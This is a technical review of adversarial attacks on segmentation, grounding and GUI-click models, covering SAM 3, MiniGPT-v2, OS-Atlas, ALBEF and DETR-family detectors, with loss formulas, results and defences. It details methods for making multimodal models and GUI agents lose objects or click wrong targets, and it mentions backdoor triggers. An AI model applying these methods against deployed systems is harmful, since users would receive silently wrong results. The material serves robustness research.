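FADE computes a new perturbation for the frame it attacks, so it can't keep up with a live camera. A universal perturbation avoids this problem because the attacker computes one pattern in advance and adds it to every frame of any video. In *Attack-Inference Aligned Universal Adversarial Attacks on Video Object Segmentation*, Shen, Liu and Ding (2026) computed such a pattern for SAM 3, a model that finds and follows every object that fits a short phrase. Their attack, AUV, made SAM 3 lose nearly all of these objects, although they computed the pattern without using any phrases.

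### How SAM 3 follows a phrase

SAM 3, a model from Meta (Carion, Gustafson and colleagues, 2025), takes a noun phrase such as "white car". For each matching object in a video, it returns an identity number and a mask, the set of pixels the object covers. Its detector and tracker share one image encoder.

The detector processes the phrase again in every frame. Much like TransRMOT, it mixes the words into the image features and uses 200 object queries to find objects in the result. An extra vector, the presence token, produces a score that estimates whether the phrase fits anything in the frame. SAM 3 multiplies each query's score by this presence score. If the presence score is 0.1, a query score of 0.9 drops to 0.09, so a low presence score removes every object at once.

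The tracker doesn't take the phrase as input. It predicts each object's mask in the next frame from a memory of that object's image features, including those from the frame in which the detector first found it. SAM 3 then compares the tracker's masks with the detector's. A detection that overlaps no existing track starts a new track. Every 16th frame, SAM 3 also resets a track to the detector's mask if the two masks have an IoU of at least 0.8 and both scores exceed 0.8.

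TransRMOT follows each object with a single vector. In SAM 3, the detector can recover a car that the tracker has lost as soon as a clean frame arrives, perhaps under a new number. But SAM 3 takes much simpler prompts than TransRMOT, made of a noun with one or two attributes. It doesn't support referring expressions such as "the left cars which are parked", and "white car" would select both cars in the running example. Carion and colleagues handle longer requests by using a multimodal language model to choose the phrases and pick among the resulting masks, but they test this combination only on still images.

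### UAP-SAM2, the predecessor

SAM 3's tracker comes from SAM 2, which doesn't accept phrases as prompts. The user marks an object with a point, box or mask, usually in the first frame, and SAM 2 follows it. Zhou, Hu and colleagues (2025) found in *Vanish into Thin Air* that attacks on the original SAM, which handles only still images, work badly on SAM 2. DarkSAM, a universal perturbation, lowered SAM's score by 98 per cent but SAM 2's by only 22 per cent. Noise in a single frame in the middle of a video also had little effect, because SAM 2 could still rely on its memory of earlier frames.

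Their own attack, UAP-SAM2, therefore perturbs every frame. To avoid dependence on a particular prompt, it divides each training frame into 256 regions and places a random prompt in each. One loss makes the object's pixels look like background to the model. Another moves the image features away from those of the clean frame, and a third makes the features of neighbouring frames dissimilar. (As printed, the second and third losses have signs that work against the first. VEIL has the same kind of problem, but the code for UAP-SAM2 is public.)

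Shen and colleagues criticize such attacks for treating all frames alike and concentrating on the output mask. The second criticism only partly applies to UAP-SAM2, since two of its three losses act on image features. Their own attack uses one loss for the first frame and another for the rest.

### Spoiling the first memory entry

An attack can empty the output mask and still leave the object in memory. The tracker computes a soft value for every pixel, and the output mask consists of the pixels with values above zero. Suppose an attack lowers the values on the parked car to −0.4, while the road around it is at −4. The output mask is then empty, but the network that writes the memory entry, called the memory encoder, uses the soft values. On a scale from 0 to 1, they correspond to 0.40 for the car and 0.02 for the road, so the entry still contains a faint outline of the car. The tracker keeps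 this first entry for the whole video and may use it to find the car again later.

The first loss compares three possible entries. $\tilde E_1$ is the entry that the tracker writes under attack. $E_1$ is the entry it would write with the mask from the clean frame, and $E_1^{\varnothing}$ the one it would write with a completely empty mask. The attacker minimises

$$\mathcal L_{\text{init}}=\frac{\lVert \tilde E_1-E_1^{\varnothing}\rVert_2^2}{hwc}+\exp\left(-\frac{10\,\lVert \tilde E_1-E_1\rVert_2^2}{hwc}\right),$$

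where $hwc$ is the number of values in an entry, so each fraction is a mean squared difference. The first term pulls the entry towards the empty one, and the second pushes it away from the correct one. Suppose the correct and empty entries differ by 0.3 on this measure. If the attack has no effect on the mask, the terms are 0.3 and 1. If it succeeds completely, they are 0 and about 0.05.

All three entries use the same perturbed frame and differ only in the mask, so the surest way to lower this loss is to make the soft mask completely empty. The attack is closer to a mask attack with a stricter test of emptiness, although Shen and colleagues present it as an attack on memory instead of on masks.

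### Flattening the features that locate the target

In later frames, the tracker compares the image features $F_i$ of frame $i$ with the stored features $B$ and forms the map

$$A_i=\operatorname{softmax}(F_iB^\top)\,B+F_i .$$

Each position in the frame receives a mixture of the stored features that resemble it, added to its own. The target normally stands out in this map, and the tracker draws the new mask from it. The second loss is the variance of the map across positions,

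$$\mathcal L_{\text{prop}}^{(i)}=\frac{1}{hwc}\sum_{x,y}\lVert \tilde A_i(x,y)-\tilde\mu_i\rVert_2^2 ,$$

where $\tilde A_i$ is the map under attack and $\tilde\mu_i$ its average over all positions. With one feature and four positions, a map with the values 5, 1, 1 and 1 has a variance of 3, and the 5 shows where the car is. If the attack turns the map into 2, 2, 2 and 2, the variance is zero and the car's position is gone.

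Shen and colleagues first minimise the first-frame loss alone, because the second loss is unlikely to work while the memory still holds a clear picture of the target. They then minimise a weighted sum of both losses over whole clips. After each step they cut the pattern back to a budget of 10/255, slightly more than the 8/255 of VEIL and FADE. The training clips come from YouTube-VOS, a large public video dataset, and the prompts in the main version are masks.

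The next table shows how much each stage contributes on DAVIS17, a set of 30 short videos, with mask prompts. The score is the average of mask overlap and outline accuracy. SAM 3 scores 92.2 on clean video.

| Frames used for training | Only first frame attacked | Only later frames attacked | All frames attacked |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 47.2 | 23.9 | 26.2 |
| Later | 70.1 | 13.6 | 28.9 |
| Both | 23.3 | 9.6 | 8.4 |

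With both stages, perturbing only the first frame lowers the score to 23.3, which is good evidence that a bad anchor does lasting harm. But a clean anchor gives almost no protection if the attacker perturbs all the later frames, which lowers the score to 9.6. Spoiling the anchor therefore adds little to an attack on the whole video.

### Results with phrases

Carion and colleagues released a benchmark, SA-Co/VEval, in which each test is a video and a noun phrase. One of its scores, pHOTA, is HOTA computed with each pair of video and phrase as a separate sample, and pDetA and pAssA are the detection and association parts of pHOTA. The other score, cgF1, counts only predictions with a confidence above 0.5. It multiplies a measure of how well the masks match when the object is present, from 0 to 100, by a measure of how well the model judges whether the object is present, from −1 to 1. On the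 SmartGlasses part, for example, SAM 3 gets 44.4 and 0.76, which give a cgF1 of about 34.

| Videos and attack | cgF1 | pHOTA | pDetA | pAssA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SA-V, clean | 29.3 | 60.7 | 44.7 | 83.2 |
| SA-V, UAP-SAM2 | 1.7 | 23.9 | 7.8 | 74.6 |
| SA-V, AUV | 0.1 | 8.5 | 1.2 | 64.3 |
| YT-Temporal-1B, clean | 50.2 | 70.5 | 60.5 | 82.7 |
| YT-Temporal-1B, UAP-SAM2 | 3.5 | 26.2 | 11.1 | 62.4 |
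| YT-Temporal-1B, AUV | 0.3 | 9.1 | 1.7 | 49.9 |
| SmartGlasses, clean | 33.5 | 60.2 | 46.2 | 79.3 |
| SmartGlasses, UAP-SAM2 | 9.1 | 36.3 | 21.4 | 62.4 |
| SmartGlasses, AUV | 1.9 | 18.4 | 6.4 | 53.4 |

The clean scores on SmartGlasses are identical to those Carion and colleagues report for its validation videos. These results are therefore easier to trust than VEIL's, whose clean scores are far above those in the trackers' own papers.

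On SA-V, detection fell by 97 per cent and association by 23 per cent. VEIL had nearly the opposite effect on TransRMOT, where AssA fell by 20 points and DetA by 6. Association accuracy covers only the objects the model still finds, so the smaller drop doesn't mean that SAM 3 keeps identities well under attack. But the two scores together show how the few remaining detections are spread. Suppose a video has 100 objects, each visible for 100 frames. If the model follows one of them perfectly and misses the other 99, DetA is 0.01 and AssA is 1. If it finds every object in just one frame, both scores are 0.01. A pAssA of 64.3 is much closer to the first case, so most objects must have gone undetected for the whole video, while SAM 3 followed a few others almost normally.

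A mask on the wrong object would also lower pDetA, so lower scores alone aren't proof that the targets vanished. They probably did vanish, because both of the attack's losses erase the target and neither promotes another object. In the published examples, such as a crowd of people and a group of eggs, all the target masks disappear together.

### Why training with masks is enough

Shen and colleagues attribute the attack's success on phrases to the similarity of the memory entries across prompts. The memory encoder receives the image features and the soft mask, but not the prompt, so if a point, a box and a mask all lead the tracker to the same car, the resulting entries should be nearly the same. The team measured average cosine similarities of 0.98 to 1.00 between entries on four datasets, compared with only 0.61 to 0.86 in the decoder, which draws the masks. An attack on the memory should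 therefore work with any prompt.

This comparison didn't include phrases. Their entries would probably be similar too, because the tracker starts from the detector's mask when the prompt is a phrase. A larger problem is that the comparison has no baseline. All the entries for a frame contain the same image features, and most of the frame is background whatever the prompt, so the entries for two different cars, or for a car and an empty mask, might also have a cosine similarity of 0.98.

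Memory alone also can't explain the results with phrases, because SAM 3's detector searches every frame for the phrase without using the memory. If AUV disabled only the tracker, the detector would keep finding the white cars and starting new tracks, and pDetA could hardly fall to 1.2. AUV must disable the detector too, although its training with masks didn't require that.

The attack most likely carries over to phrases through the image encoder that the detector shares with the tracker. The map $A_i$ includes the image features $F_i$ directly, so flattening the map also pushes the attacker to flatten the features that the detector receives. Results on still images, which involve no video memory, support this. When Shen and colleagues tested AUV on RefCOCO, a dataset of photographs with referring expressions, SAM 3's average mask overlap fell from 60.9 to 12.2. Older attacks, which lack AUV's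 memory losses, also carried over to phrases. A universal perturbation from plain PGD lowered pHOTA on SA-V to 33.5.

Two other attacks on SAM 3 target the detector from the start. *Universal Cross-Prompt Adversarial Attacks on Promptable Concept Segmentation* (Zhou, Hu and colleagues, 2026) introduces AdvPCS, which lowers the detector's scores directly. For each training object, AdvPCS tries several phrasings, points and boxes and keeps those to which the detector responds most strongly. It then pushes the presence score and the objects' own scores towards one per cent for all three kinds of prompt. With phrases, the average mask overlap on SA-Co videos fell from 68.48 to 0.00. UAP-SAM2, trained on the same data, lowered it to 1.18, so this test can show almost no advantage from attacking the detector's scores.

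Wang, Zhang and Yang (2026), in *Universal Concept Disruption for SAM3 Image Segmentation*, provide better evidence about the cause. Their perturbation, UCD, combines a loss on the detector's scores with losses on the masks and the image features. It lowered average precision, a measure of mask quality from 0 to 100, from 59.43 to 18.73 across five sets of still images. Removing the loss on the shared image features weakened the attack most. Lowering only the presence score reduced average precision only to 57.34. A perturbation trained with grids of points instead of phrases still lowered average precision for phrases to between 26 and 28. Because the attack works on still images, prompt-independent attacks on SAM 3 don't need to go through its memory.

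Wang and colleagues also show that small changes to the pixels aren't enough by themselves. In their tests, with a budget of 8/255 and only 100 training images, DarkSAM left SAM 3's precision at 59.52. This result is a rough substitute for the random-noise control that the AUV experiments lack. But in the AUV experiments, with a larger budget and much longer training, DarkSAM halved pHOTA on SA-V. Rankings of universal attacks evidently depend a good deal on training time.

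### Losing the object without attacking the words

An attacker can therefore stop a system from connecting words with objects without changing the words or knowing them in advance. Once the pattern exists, AUV, unlike VEIL, does not need the user's expression or the true referents, and adding the pattern to a frame takes almost no time. The attacker still has to alter the video digitally, and in the tests with phrases the pattern was on every frame instead of two to five.

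In the street scene, a user who asks SAM 3 for "white car" would probably get neither car. AUV cannot make the moving car appear to be the parked one. Someone searching hours of footage for a car may see no reason to doubt the empty result, because it is also the correct answer when no white car is present.

SAM 3 might recover quickly if the perturbation stopped. Wang and colleagues added UCD to the first part of 15-frame clips and scored only the clean frames that followed. Average precision fell by 4.00 points after one perturbed frame, and from 53.94 to 43.58 on the last frame when the first 14 were perturbed. These losses are modest compared with the drop from 92.2 to 23.3 that AUV caused with mask prompts by perturbing only the first frame. With phrases, the detector can find the objects again, while with masks the tracker has only its memory. But UCD's training didn't target memory,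 which could also explain the smaller losses. Testing AUV on phrases with only the first frame perturbed would settle this, but Shen and colleagues don't report that test.

Nobody has reported a universal perturbation against TransRMOT or TempRMOT. Each relies on one image network for everything it detects, so an attack through shared features seems possible. A pattern made for SAM 3 would probably not work on them because their image network is different, so the attacker would have to compute a new pattern.

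### Smaller budgets

Shen and colleagues also tested smaller perturbation budgets, but not with phrase prompts. The table shows SAM 3's scores with mask prompts. The two MOSE datasets contain crowded scenes in which objects often disappear and return.

| Budget | DAVIS17 | YouTube-VOS 2019 | MOSEv1 | MOSEv2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 92.2 | 89.7 | 78.4 | 60.3 |
| 4/255 | 55.6 | 41.0 | 30.3 | 21.0 |
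| 6/255 | 18.1 | 23.7 | 32.4 | 29.7 |
| 8/255 | 12.3 | 17.6 | 24.8 | 23.1 |
| 10/255 | 8.4 | 14.0 | 21.1 | 24.6 |

On DAVIS17, most of the effect disappears when the perturbation budget drops from 6/255 to 4/255. On MOSEv2, however, the smallest budget does the most damage. A larger budget permits every pattern that a smaller one does, so training can't have found the best pattern for MOSEv2 at 10/255. The closest evidence for phrase prompts comes from UCD, which at 4/255 lowered average precision on still images only from 59.43 to 56.73.

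### Defences

Shen and colleagues tested several defences on DAVIS17, but none with phrase prompts. AUV remained effective when they blurred the frames slightly, kept only one of every few frames, or set the model's smallest weights to zero. Dropping frames predictably failed, because the remaining frames contain the same pattern.

AUV remained effective even when Shen and colleagues supplied the true mask again at intervals ranging from every second frame to every 25th. A correct mask gives the tracker fresh information about the target, but the tracker still combines it with features from a perturbed frame, and the next frame is perturbed too.

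SAM 3's built-in version, which resets tracks every 16th frame, is even weaker under this attack. It takes its masks from the detector and acts only on confident detections, so it cannot reset a track once the detector stops finding the object. An independent source of prompts, such as a person or a different detector, would at least not fail for the same reason.

Changes to the memory helped slightly. The version of SAM 2 used in these tests scored 89.0 with mask prompts on clean video and 12.1 under AUV. Randomly dropping three quarters of the ordinary memory entries raised the score under attack to 18.2, but this defence kept the anchor, which AUV's first loss corrupts. SAMURAI, an extension of SAM 2 that uses motion to select which frames to keep in memory, scored 20.7 under attack. SAM2Long and DAM4SAM, which also select memory entries more carefully, scored about 16.

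Wang and colleagues tested defences against UCD using phrases as prompts. One defence combined the results for four wordings, such as "a photo of" the object and "all" of the objects. It lowered average precision on clean images from 59.43 to 16.55, and the attack lowered it further to 2.03. Retraining the detector's final layers on perturbed images preserved the clean score but raised the score under attack only from 18.73 to 20.84. A filter that removed unstable tracks reduced the damage in later clean frames but lowered the score on clean video by about 16 points.

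An attacker needs white-box access to the model to compute the AUV pattern, and Shen and colleagues offer no method that uses only black-box queries. They also attacked SAM 2, Cutie and XMem successfully, but they computed a new pattern for each model, so those results provide little evidence about whether a pattern transfers between models. A pattern can still work on a close relative of the model the attacker computed it for. When Wang and colleagues applied UCD to SAM 3.1 without using that model's parameters, average precision fell from 45.75 to 13.66. Keeping the parameters of a modified SAM 3 secret may therefore give little protection.

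None of these defences exploits the fact that the pattern is the same in every frame. A defender who obtained a copy of the pattern could subtract it almost perfectly. Even without a copy, averaging many frames from different scenes might reveal it, because the scenes blur together while the pattern stays. An attacker could respond by alternating between several patterns, but would have to compute each one.

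## Moving the box: attacks on grounding in still images

VEIL's scores don't show whether a tracker under attack followed the wrong object or lost the right one. This is easier to study in still images, where an attack has no track or memory to disrupt. The model receives one picture and one expression and returns one box. If the box lands on a different object, the attack has made the model match the expression to the wrong object. All the results below come from single-image models, not trackers.

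### RefCOCO and what counts as a correct box

Researchers call this task referring expression comprehension and usually measure performance on three datasets of everyday photographs from the COCO collection. RefCOCO has 142,209 expressions, according to *Proxy-Embedding as an Adversarial Teacher* (2025). RefCOCO+ annotators were not allowed to use location words such as "left", so they had to describe appearance. RefCOCOg has longer expressions. RefCOCO and RefCOCO+ each have a test A set, which shows people, and a test B set, which shows other objects.

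A prediction is correct if its IoU with the true box exceeds 0.5. *Synthetic Visual Genome* (2025) reports an average accuracy of 88.8 per cent across the three datasets for Robin-3B, a model with three billion parameters. A box of the right size that is shifted sideways by a third of its width has an IoU of exactly 0.5, so it counts as wrong even though most of it still covers the right car. A fall in accuracy therefore doesn't prove that the model chose another object.

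*FORUM* (2026) warns that a model can often solve RefCOCO from the category name alone, without using the rest of the expression. But in *InstanceBench* (2026), which tests models that return masks, replacing each expression with its category name lowered the average mask overlap by 37 to 45 points. When the new expression described another object of the same category, 90 to 94 per cent of the predictions moved towards that object. An attacker who changes only the image therefore has to overcome the influence of the words to make the model choose the wrong object.

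### Four attacks on a model that writes its boxes

Some multimodal language models write the coordinates of a box as text, one token (a short piece of text) at a time. Gao, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness for Visual Grounding of Multimodal Large Language Models*, attacked one such model, the seven-billion-parameter MiniGPT-v2. They had access to its parameters and used 100 PGD steps with a budget of 16/255, twice that of VEIL. This design is still in use. Qwen3.5, a newer model, can also write box coordinates, according to *VLM-guided Grounding Expert for Generalised Referring Expression Comprehension* (2026).

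The simplest attack ignores the words and the boxes. If $f$ is the image encoder, $x$ the original picture and $x'$ the altered one, the attacker pushes the image features as far as possible from where they were:

$$\max_{x'}\ \lVert f(x')-f(x)\rVert_2^2 .$$

Another attack makes the correct coordinates unlikely. Let $t_i$ be an expression and $b_i^1,\dots,b_i^L$ the tokens of its correct box. The attacker solves

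$$\min_{x'}\ \sum_{j=1}^{L}\log p\big(b_i^{j}\mid b_i^{1},\dots,b_i^{j-1},\,x',\,t_i\big).$$

The sum is the logarithm of the probability that the model outputs the whole box correctly. Both attacks are untargeted, so they succeed if the model outputs any wrong box.

For a targeted attack, the attacker replaces the correct box in this formula with a false one and maximises the sum. In the exclusive attack, every expression gets the same false box, which is in the top left corner and covers 4 per cent of the picture. In the permuted attack, expression $i$ gets the box of object $(i+1) \bmod N$, where $N$ is the number of objects and the numbering starts at 0.

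The table applies both to the street scene with the cyclist. The boxes are invented, and their coordinates (left, top, right, bottom) are percentages of the picture's width and height.

| Expression | Correct box | Exclusive target | Permuted target |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0: "the parked car" | 11, 50, 29, 70 | 0, 0, 20, 20 | 30, 52, 42, 64 (moving car) |
| 1: "the moving car" | 30, 52, 42, 64 | 0, 0, 20, 20 | 81, 50, 89, 70 (cyclist) |
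| 2: "the cyclist" | 81, 50, 89, 70 | 0, 0, 20, 20 | 11, 50, 29, 70 (parked car) |

With only two objects, the permutation is a plain swap.

The results below are the percentages of expressions for which the box is still correct after an untargeted attack or matches the attacker's target after a targeted one.

| Attack on MiniGPT-v2 | RefCOCO validation | RefCOCO+ validation | RefCOCOg validation | Average of all eight splits |
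|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, no attack | 84.96 | 76.22 | 81.61 | 81.15 |
| Correct, image features disturbed | 29.58 | 21.86 | 19.28 | 23.24 |
| Correct, true coordinates made unlikely | 43.60 | 36.18 | 36.74 | 38.90 |
| Corner box, no attack | 0.14 | 0.11 | 0.20 | 0.13 |
| Corner box, attacked | 62.12 | 61.93 | 60.96 | 61.84 |
| Next object's box, no attack | 5.69 | 10.65 | 10.09 | 8.89 |
| Next object's box, attacked | 27.87 | 29.91 | 30.12 | 30.14 |

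(Gao and colleagues give the average for the attack on the true coordinates as 33.90, but their eight results average 38.90.)

MiniGPT-v2 already returns the next object's box for 8.89 per cent of expressions without any attack, so the attack adds about 21 percentage points. The baseline seems to be ordinary confusion between objects, because it rises and falls with the model's error rate and makes up 38 to 56 per cent of the errors on clean images in every split. Success is also counted separately for each expression. If the three expressions in the street scene succeeded independently at 30 per cent each, all three boxes would rotate together in fewer than 3 per cent of cases.

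### Digits and distances

Disturbing the image features did more harm than attacking the coordinates, even though it requires neither the expression nor the true box. Gao and colleagues suggest that attacking the coordinates mainly affects text generation, which matters less in a task that depends on the image. A later attack on a different kind of grounding model suggests a simpler explanation, that the loss was poorly chosen.

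*MissClick* (Ran and Zhao, 2026) attacks models that take a screenshot and an instruction and output where to click. OS-Atlas outputs a box and clicks its centre, while UGround outputs a single point. Both use a scale from 0 to 1000 and write each digit as a separate token. In the number 950, changing the first digit by one moves the click by 100 units, while changing the last digit by one moves it by one unit. The loss used by Gao and colleagues treats these two errors as equal.

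For an untargeted attack, MissClick computes an average coordinate from the model's probabilities. If $p_j(v)$ is the probability of the digit $v$ at position $j$, and $a_j$ is the place value (100, 10 or 1), the coordinate is

$$\tilde c=\sum_j a_j\sum_{v=0}^{9} v\,p_j(v).$$

PGD then maximises the squared distance between the resulting click and the correct one. The click missed its target in 75.07 per cent of cases on OS-Atlas and 72.93 per cent on UGround. Disturbing the image features caused misses in 58.45 and 42.21 per cent of cases, and Gao and colleagues' loss in only 37.91 and 27.07 per cent. An attack through the written coordinates can outperform one on the image features, as long as its loss measures how far the click moves.

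Averages are a bad guide when the attacker wants one particular place. Suppose the target digit is 5 and the model gives the digits 1, 8 and 9 probabilities of 0.48, 0.16 and 0.36. The average is exactly 5, but the model writes 1. The targeted version of MissClick therefore raises the probability of each target digit $d_j$ directly, by minimising

$$\mathcal L=-\frac{\sum_j a_j\log p_j(d_j)}{\sum_j a_j}.$$

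The sums run over every digit of every coordinate. The targets were real buttons, icons or pieces of text, chosen at random from those that didn't overlap the correct element.

| Targeted loss, budget 16/255 | OS-Atlas | UGround |
|---|---|---|
| All tokens of the answer, equal weights | 13.13% | 15.61% |
| Digits only, equal weights | 35.24% | 50.69% |
| Digits only, weighted by place value | 44.86% | 62.67% |

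Most of the improvement came from excluding non-digit tokens, and weighting by place value added another 10 to 12 points. On a smaller set of tasks with a budget of 8/255, the attack still succeeded in 40.15 and 55.84 per cent of cases.

These are the best results here for sending a model to a wrong but real object, and they suggest that the 30 per cent reported by Gao and colleagues understates what an attacker could do. But the perturbations are fragile. Those that Ran and Zhao computed for one model reached the target on the other in only 3.37 and 8.71 per cent of cases. JPEG compression or a slight blur cut targeted success below 5 per cent on both models, but also lowered accuracy on clean images by up to five points. The attack was not designed to withstand either filter, though.

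### Why exchanging objects is harder than causing errors

An untargeted attack is far easier than a permutation, since nearly every box in the picture counts as a success. Sending every expression to the corner works twice as often as sending each to its neighbour. Gao and colleagues suggest that this is because the corner box is larger and always in the same place, while the permuted targets vary.

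Size is probably not the reason. The corner box covers 4 per cent of the picture, and Junhua Mao and colleagues built RefCOCOg using only objects whose boxes cover at least 5 per cent. The permutation was no easier on RefCOCOg than on the other datasets. Ran and Zhao also sorted their targets into four groups by size. On OS-Atlas, MissClick hit 46.8 per cent of the smallest targets and 46.2 per cent of the largest. On UGround, it hit 59.6 per cent of the smallest and 66.8 per cent of the largest. When the loss weighted all tokens equally, which is the version closest to the loss Gao and colleagues used, the smallest targets were easier to hit than the largest on both models.

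The target's fixed position is not a convincing explanation either. PGD starts afresh on every picture, so it carries nothing over from one to the next. At most, the corner's coordinates might be unusually easy for the model to write. Zhao, Chen and Wang (2025), in *On the Robustness of GUI Grounding Models Against Image Attacks*, used the same kind of loss and the same budget to send clicks to a fixed corner that covers 0.04 per cent of a screenshot. They succeeded in 76.33 per cent of cases on SeeClick, an older model that takes small pictures. At the same low resolution, they succeeded in 23.30 per cent on UGround and 3.66 per cent on OS-Atlas. At high resolution, those rates fell to 9.85 and 0.43 per cent. The model and the resolution evidently matter much more than whether the target stays in one place.

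If anything, distance would make the permutation easier, because a neighbouring object is often closer to the correct one than the corner of the picture is. MissClick's success rate fell to 32.0 per cent on OS-Atlas and 52.0 per cent on UGround for the quarter of targets farthest from the correct element.

A better explanation may be the number of different answers that one image has to produce. When every expression leads to the corner, the perturbation can make the model ignore the words. A permutation has to preserve the distinctions between expressions, because "the parked car" and "the cyclist" must lead to boxes around different wrong objects.

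This explanation works only if a single altered picture serves all the expressions. The published formulas contain one expression each, and Gao and colleagues don't state whether they summed them over all of a picture's expressions. If they computed a new perturbation for every expression, the permutation attack was a series of ordinary targeted attacks, and the gap remains unexplained. Running the permutation attack both ways would settle the matter. So would repeating the exclusive attack with false boxes copied from other pictures, which would vary the size and position but keep one answer for all expressions.

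For the two white cars, an attacker who knows that the user will ask for "the left cars which are parked" needs only that expression to fail. The attacker would not need a full permutation and can ignore what happens to the cyclist.

### A model that ranks boxes by a heat map

ALBEF, a vision-language model from 2021, locates an object by ranking candidate boxes supplied in advance, rather than by outputting coordinates. Its fusion encoder combines the image and the expression into one vector $e$, and the product $e\cdot\omega_1$ with a learned vector $\omega_1$ scores how well the whole image matches the expression. ALBEF uses the gradient of this score to compute a heat map of the parts of the image that contribute most to it, then ranks the boxes by the heat inside them.

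Zheng, Jiang and Deng (2024), in *A Unified Understanding of Adversarial Vulnerability Regarding Unimodal Models and Vision-Language Pre-training*, present the feature guidance attack, which pushes a model's vectors away from the right answer instead of merely away from their old position. ALBEF's matching classifier has a second vector, $\omega_0$, for "no match". The attacker maximises

$$\mathcal L=-\ln\frac{e^{\,e\cdot\omega_1}}{e^{\,e\cdot\omega_0}+e^{\,e\cdot\omega_1}},\qquad \frac{\partial\mathcal L}{\partial e}=p_0\,(\omega_0-\omega_1),$$

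where $p_0$ is the current probability of "no match". (The large $e$ in the exponentials is Euler's number.) The direction $\omega_0-\omega_1$ never changes, so each step pushes the combined vector straight from "match" towards "no match".

With a budget of 2/255 and ten steps, the attack lowered ALBEF's accuracy on the RefCOCO+ validation set from 58.44 to 36.54 per cent. Accuracy fell from 65.91 to 42.18 per cent on test A and from 46.25 to 29.33 per cent on test B. An attack that only pushed the vectors away from their clean position lowered validation accuracy to 45.78 per cent, so pushing them in a chosen direction makes the attack more effective.

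The damage varied widely between tasks. The same attack lowered ALBEF's accuracy at judging whether a picture supports a sentence from 79.91 to 5.66 per cent. Its accuracy at answering questions fell only from 75.83 to 48.70 per cent, about the same proportional drop as for grounding. Grounding accuracy probably fell less than sentence judgement partly because the attack can't change the candidate boxes, and even a random pick from a short list is sometimes right. Another likely reason is that the loss lowers the overall score but doesn't control where the heatmap peaks, so a picture can match the expression badly while the peak stays on the parked car.

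The difference is clearer with a patch attack. When Zheng and colleagues confined the attack to 2 per cent of the picture but allowed any change inside it, accuracy on sentences fell to 5.23 per cent, while grounding fell only from 58.44 to 55.92 per cent. In a targeted variant, they pulled the image vector towards the text, and in their examples the heat map shifted onto the patch. This suggests that placing such a patch on a wrong object could promote it, but they show only a few pictures and report no success rate.

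*GLEAM* (2025) describes three ways heat maps fail under attack. The heat may drift to the wrong region, spread over the whole picture, or miss every relevant region. Only drift would make a model consistently pick the moving car. The perturbations in these examples came from an attack on image search, so their effect carried over from one task to another.

An attacker may not need the matching score. *VEAttack* (2025) attacks only CLIP's image encoder. With perturbations of up to 2/255, it lowered the accuracy of ReCLIP, which uses CLIP to choose among candidate boxes, from 48.2 to 27.1 per cent on the RefCOCO validation set. The drop in percentage points is similar to ALBEF's, and both models chose from a fixed list of boxes.

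### Detectors prompted with text

Grounding DINO is a widely used detector that takes a free-text description instead of a fixed list of categories. *Backdoor Attacks on Open Vocabulary Object Detectors via Multi-Modal Prompt Tuning* (2025), which plants a hidden trigger in the detector, describes a design in which the text helps select the object queries and a decoder then lets those queries attend to both the image and the text. A perturbation could therefore keep the right object from becoming a query or corrupt its query later in the decoder.

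The most direct evidence on text-prompted detectors comes from Zhou and colleagues' attack on SAM 3, which lowered the detector's scores until no masks were left. The evidence on Grounding DINO is indirect. Grounding DINO extends DINO, an older detector that recognises only fixed categories, and attacks on DINO and its relatives are very effective.

Yahn, Tekin and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Attention Perturbations for Large Object Detection Transformers*, attacked twelve such detectors with a method called AFOG. AFOG jointly learns a perturbation $P$ and a map $A$ of where the image is most vulnerable, then adds their product to the image. One variant is designed to make the detector miss all objects, and another to make it detect false ones. *Corrupting Attention* (2026) uses a loss that targets the detector's attention, with a perturbation budget of 8/255 and only ten steps. The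 table gives mean average precision on COCO, from 0 to 100.

| Detector | Clean | AFOG | AFOG, vanishing | AFOG, false objects | Attention attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DETR (ResNet-50) | 42.1 | 4.1 | 4.5 | 9.8 | 0.97 |
| Deformable DETR | 44.5 | 4.8 | 1.5 | 7.1 | – |
| DINO (Swin-L) | 56.8 | 7.3 | 2.4 | 8.6 | 1.44 |

Adding text to such a detector is unlikely to protect it, because the words can't restore image features that the attack has destroyed. The results may matter even more for TransRMOT, which is based on MOTR, which in turn grew out of Deformable DETR. But the results concern missed or invented objects, so precision near zero doesn't show that an attacker could make the detector select the moving car when the query is "parked car".

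An attack that changes what kind of object the model sees comes closer to that. CRAFT, from *One Object, Multiple Lies* (2025), makes models such as Florence-2 misidentify an object consistently across captions, detection, region labels and localisation. Its successor, *Two Sides of the Same Coin* (2026), tests this on 3,000 COCO images with a budget of 32/255, four times VEIL's. If a model takes a bus for a boat, it will also point to the bus when someone asks for the boat. This does not carry over to swapping one white car for another, because both already belong to the same category.

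### From one picture to a video

An attack on a still image shows that one frame can be disturbed, but a tracker may combine several. Suppose it followed whichever object won the most votes over five frames, and the attacker succeeded in each frame independently. At the permutation's rate of 30 per cent, the wrong object would win in about 16 per cent of cases. At 62 per cent, the rate for the corner, it would win in about 71 per cent. Combining frames this way lowers the success rate of an attack that usually fails but raises it for one that usually works. Successive views of a street are nearly alike, so real frames are not independent, and an attack may well succeed in all five or in none. TempRMOT also combines frames through attention, whose result doesn't have to match the majority.

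Suppression can have a quite different effect in a tracker. ALBEF and MiniGPT-v2 were asked for one box per expression, so lowering the right object's score tends to produce a wrong box. TransRMOT can return no box, as happens if an attack lowers the parked car's referring score below 0.4 and leaves the moving car's unchanged. Accuracy on RefCOCO therefore can't be used to predict how often a tracker would follow the wrong car.

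The difficulty of steering written coordinates may not protect newer trackers either. YesTrack needs only a yes or a no from its language model, so to swap the two cars, an attacker would have to flip one yes and one no rather than get a whole string of digits right.

Some expressions depend on whether an object moves, which these datasets cannot show. A photograph can show a car at the kerb but not whether it stayed there, so RefCOCO cannot test an attack on "parked" when the evidence is the car's position over time. The attacker would have to falsify the car's apparent motion consistently across frames, and perturbations computed separately for each frame are not designed to do that.

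## Changing the words, and attacks that survive a change of words

VEIL and most of the attacks on grounding need the user's exact expression, which an attacker will rarely know. Someone looking for the car at the kerb might type "the parked car", "the car by the kerb" or "the white car that isn't moving", and a perturbation computed for one of these phrases may not work against the others. AUV avoids this problem by not using the words at all. *MBA* (Chen, Fu and colleagues, 2025), also titled *Proxy-Embedding as an Adversarial Teacher*, keeps the words in the computation but is designed to produce a perturbation that works for any wording.

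Their targets are referring expression segmentation models, which take one image and one expression and return a mask of the described object. These models do not track objects and have no memory of earlier frames. Apart from the tests on Refer-KITTI-V2 near the end, all the results below come from still images.

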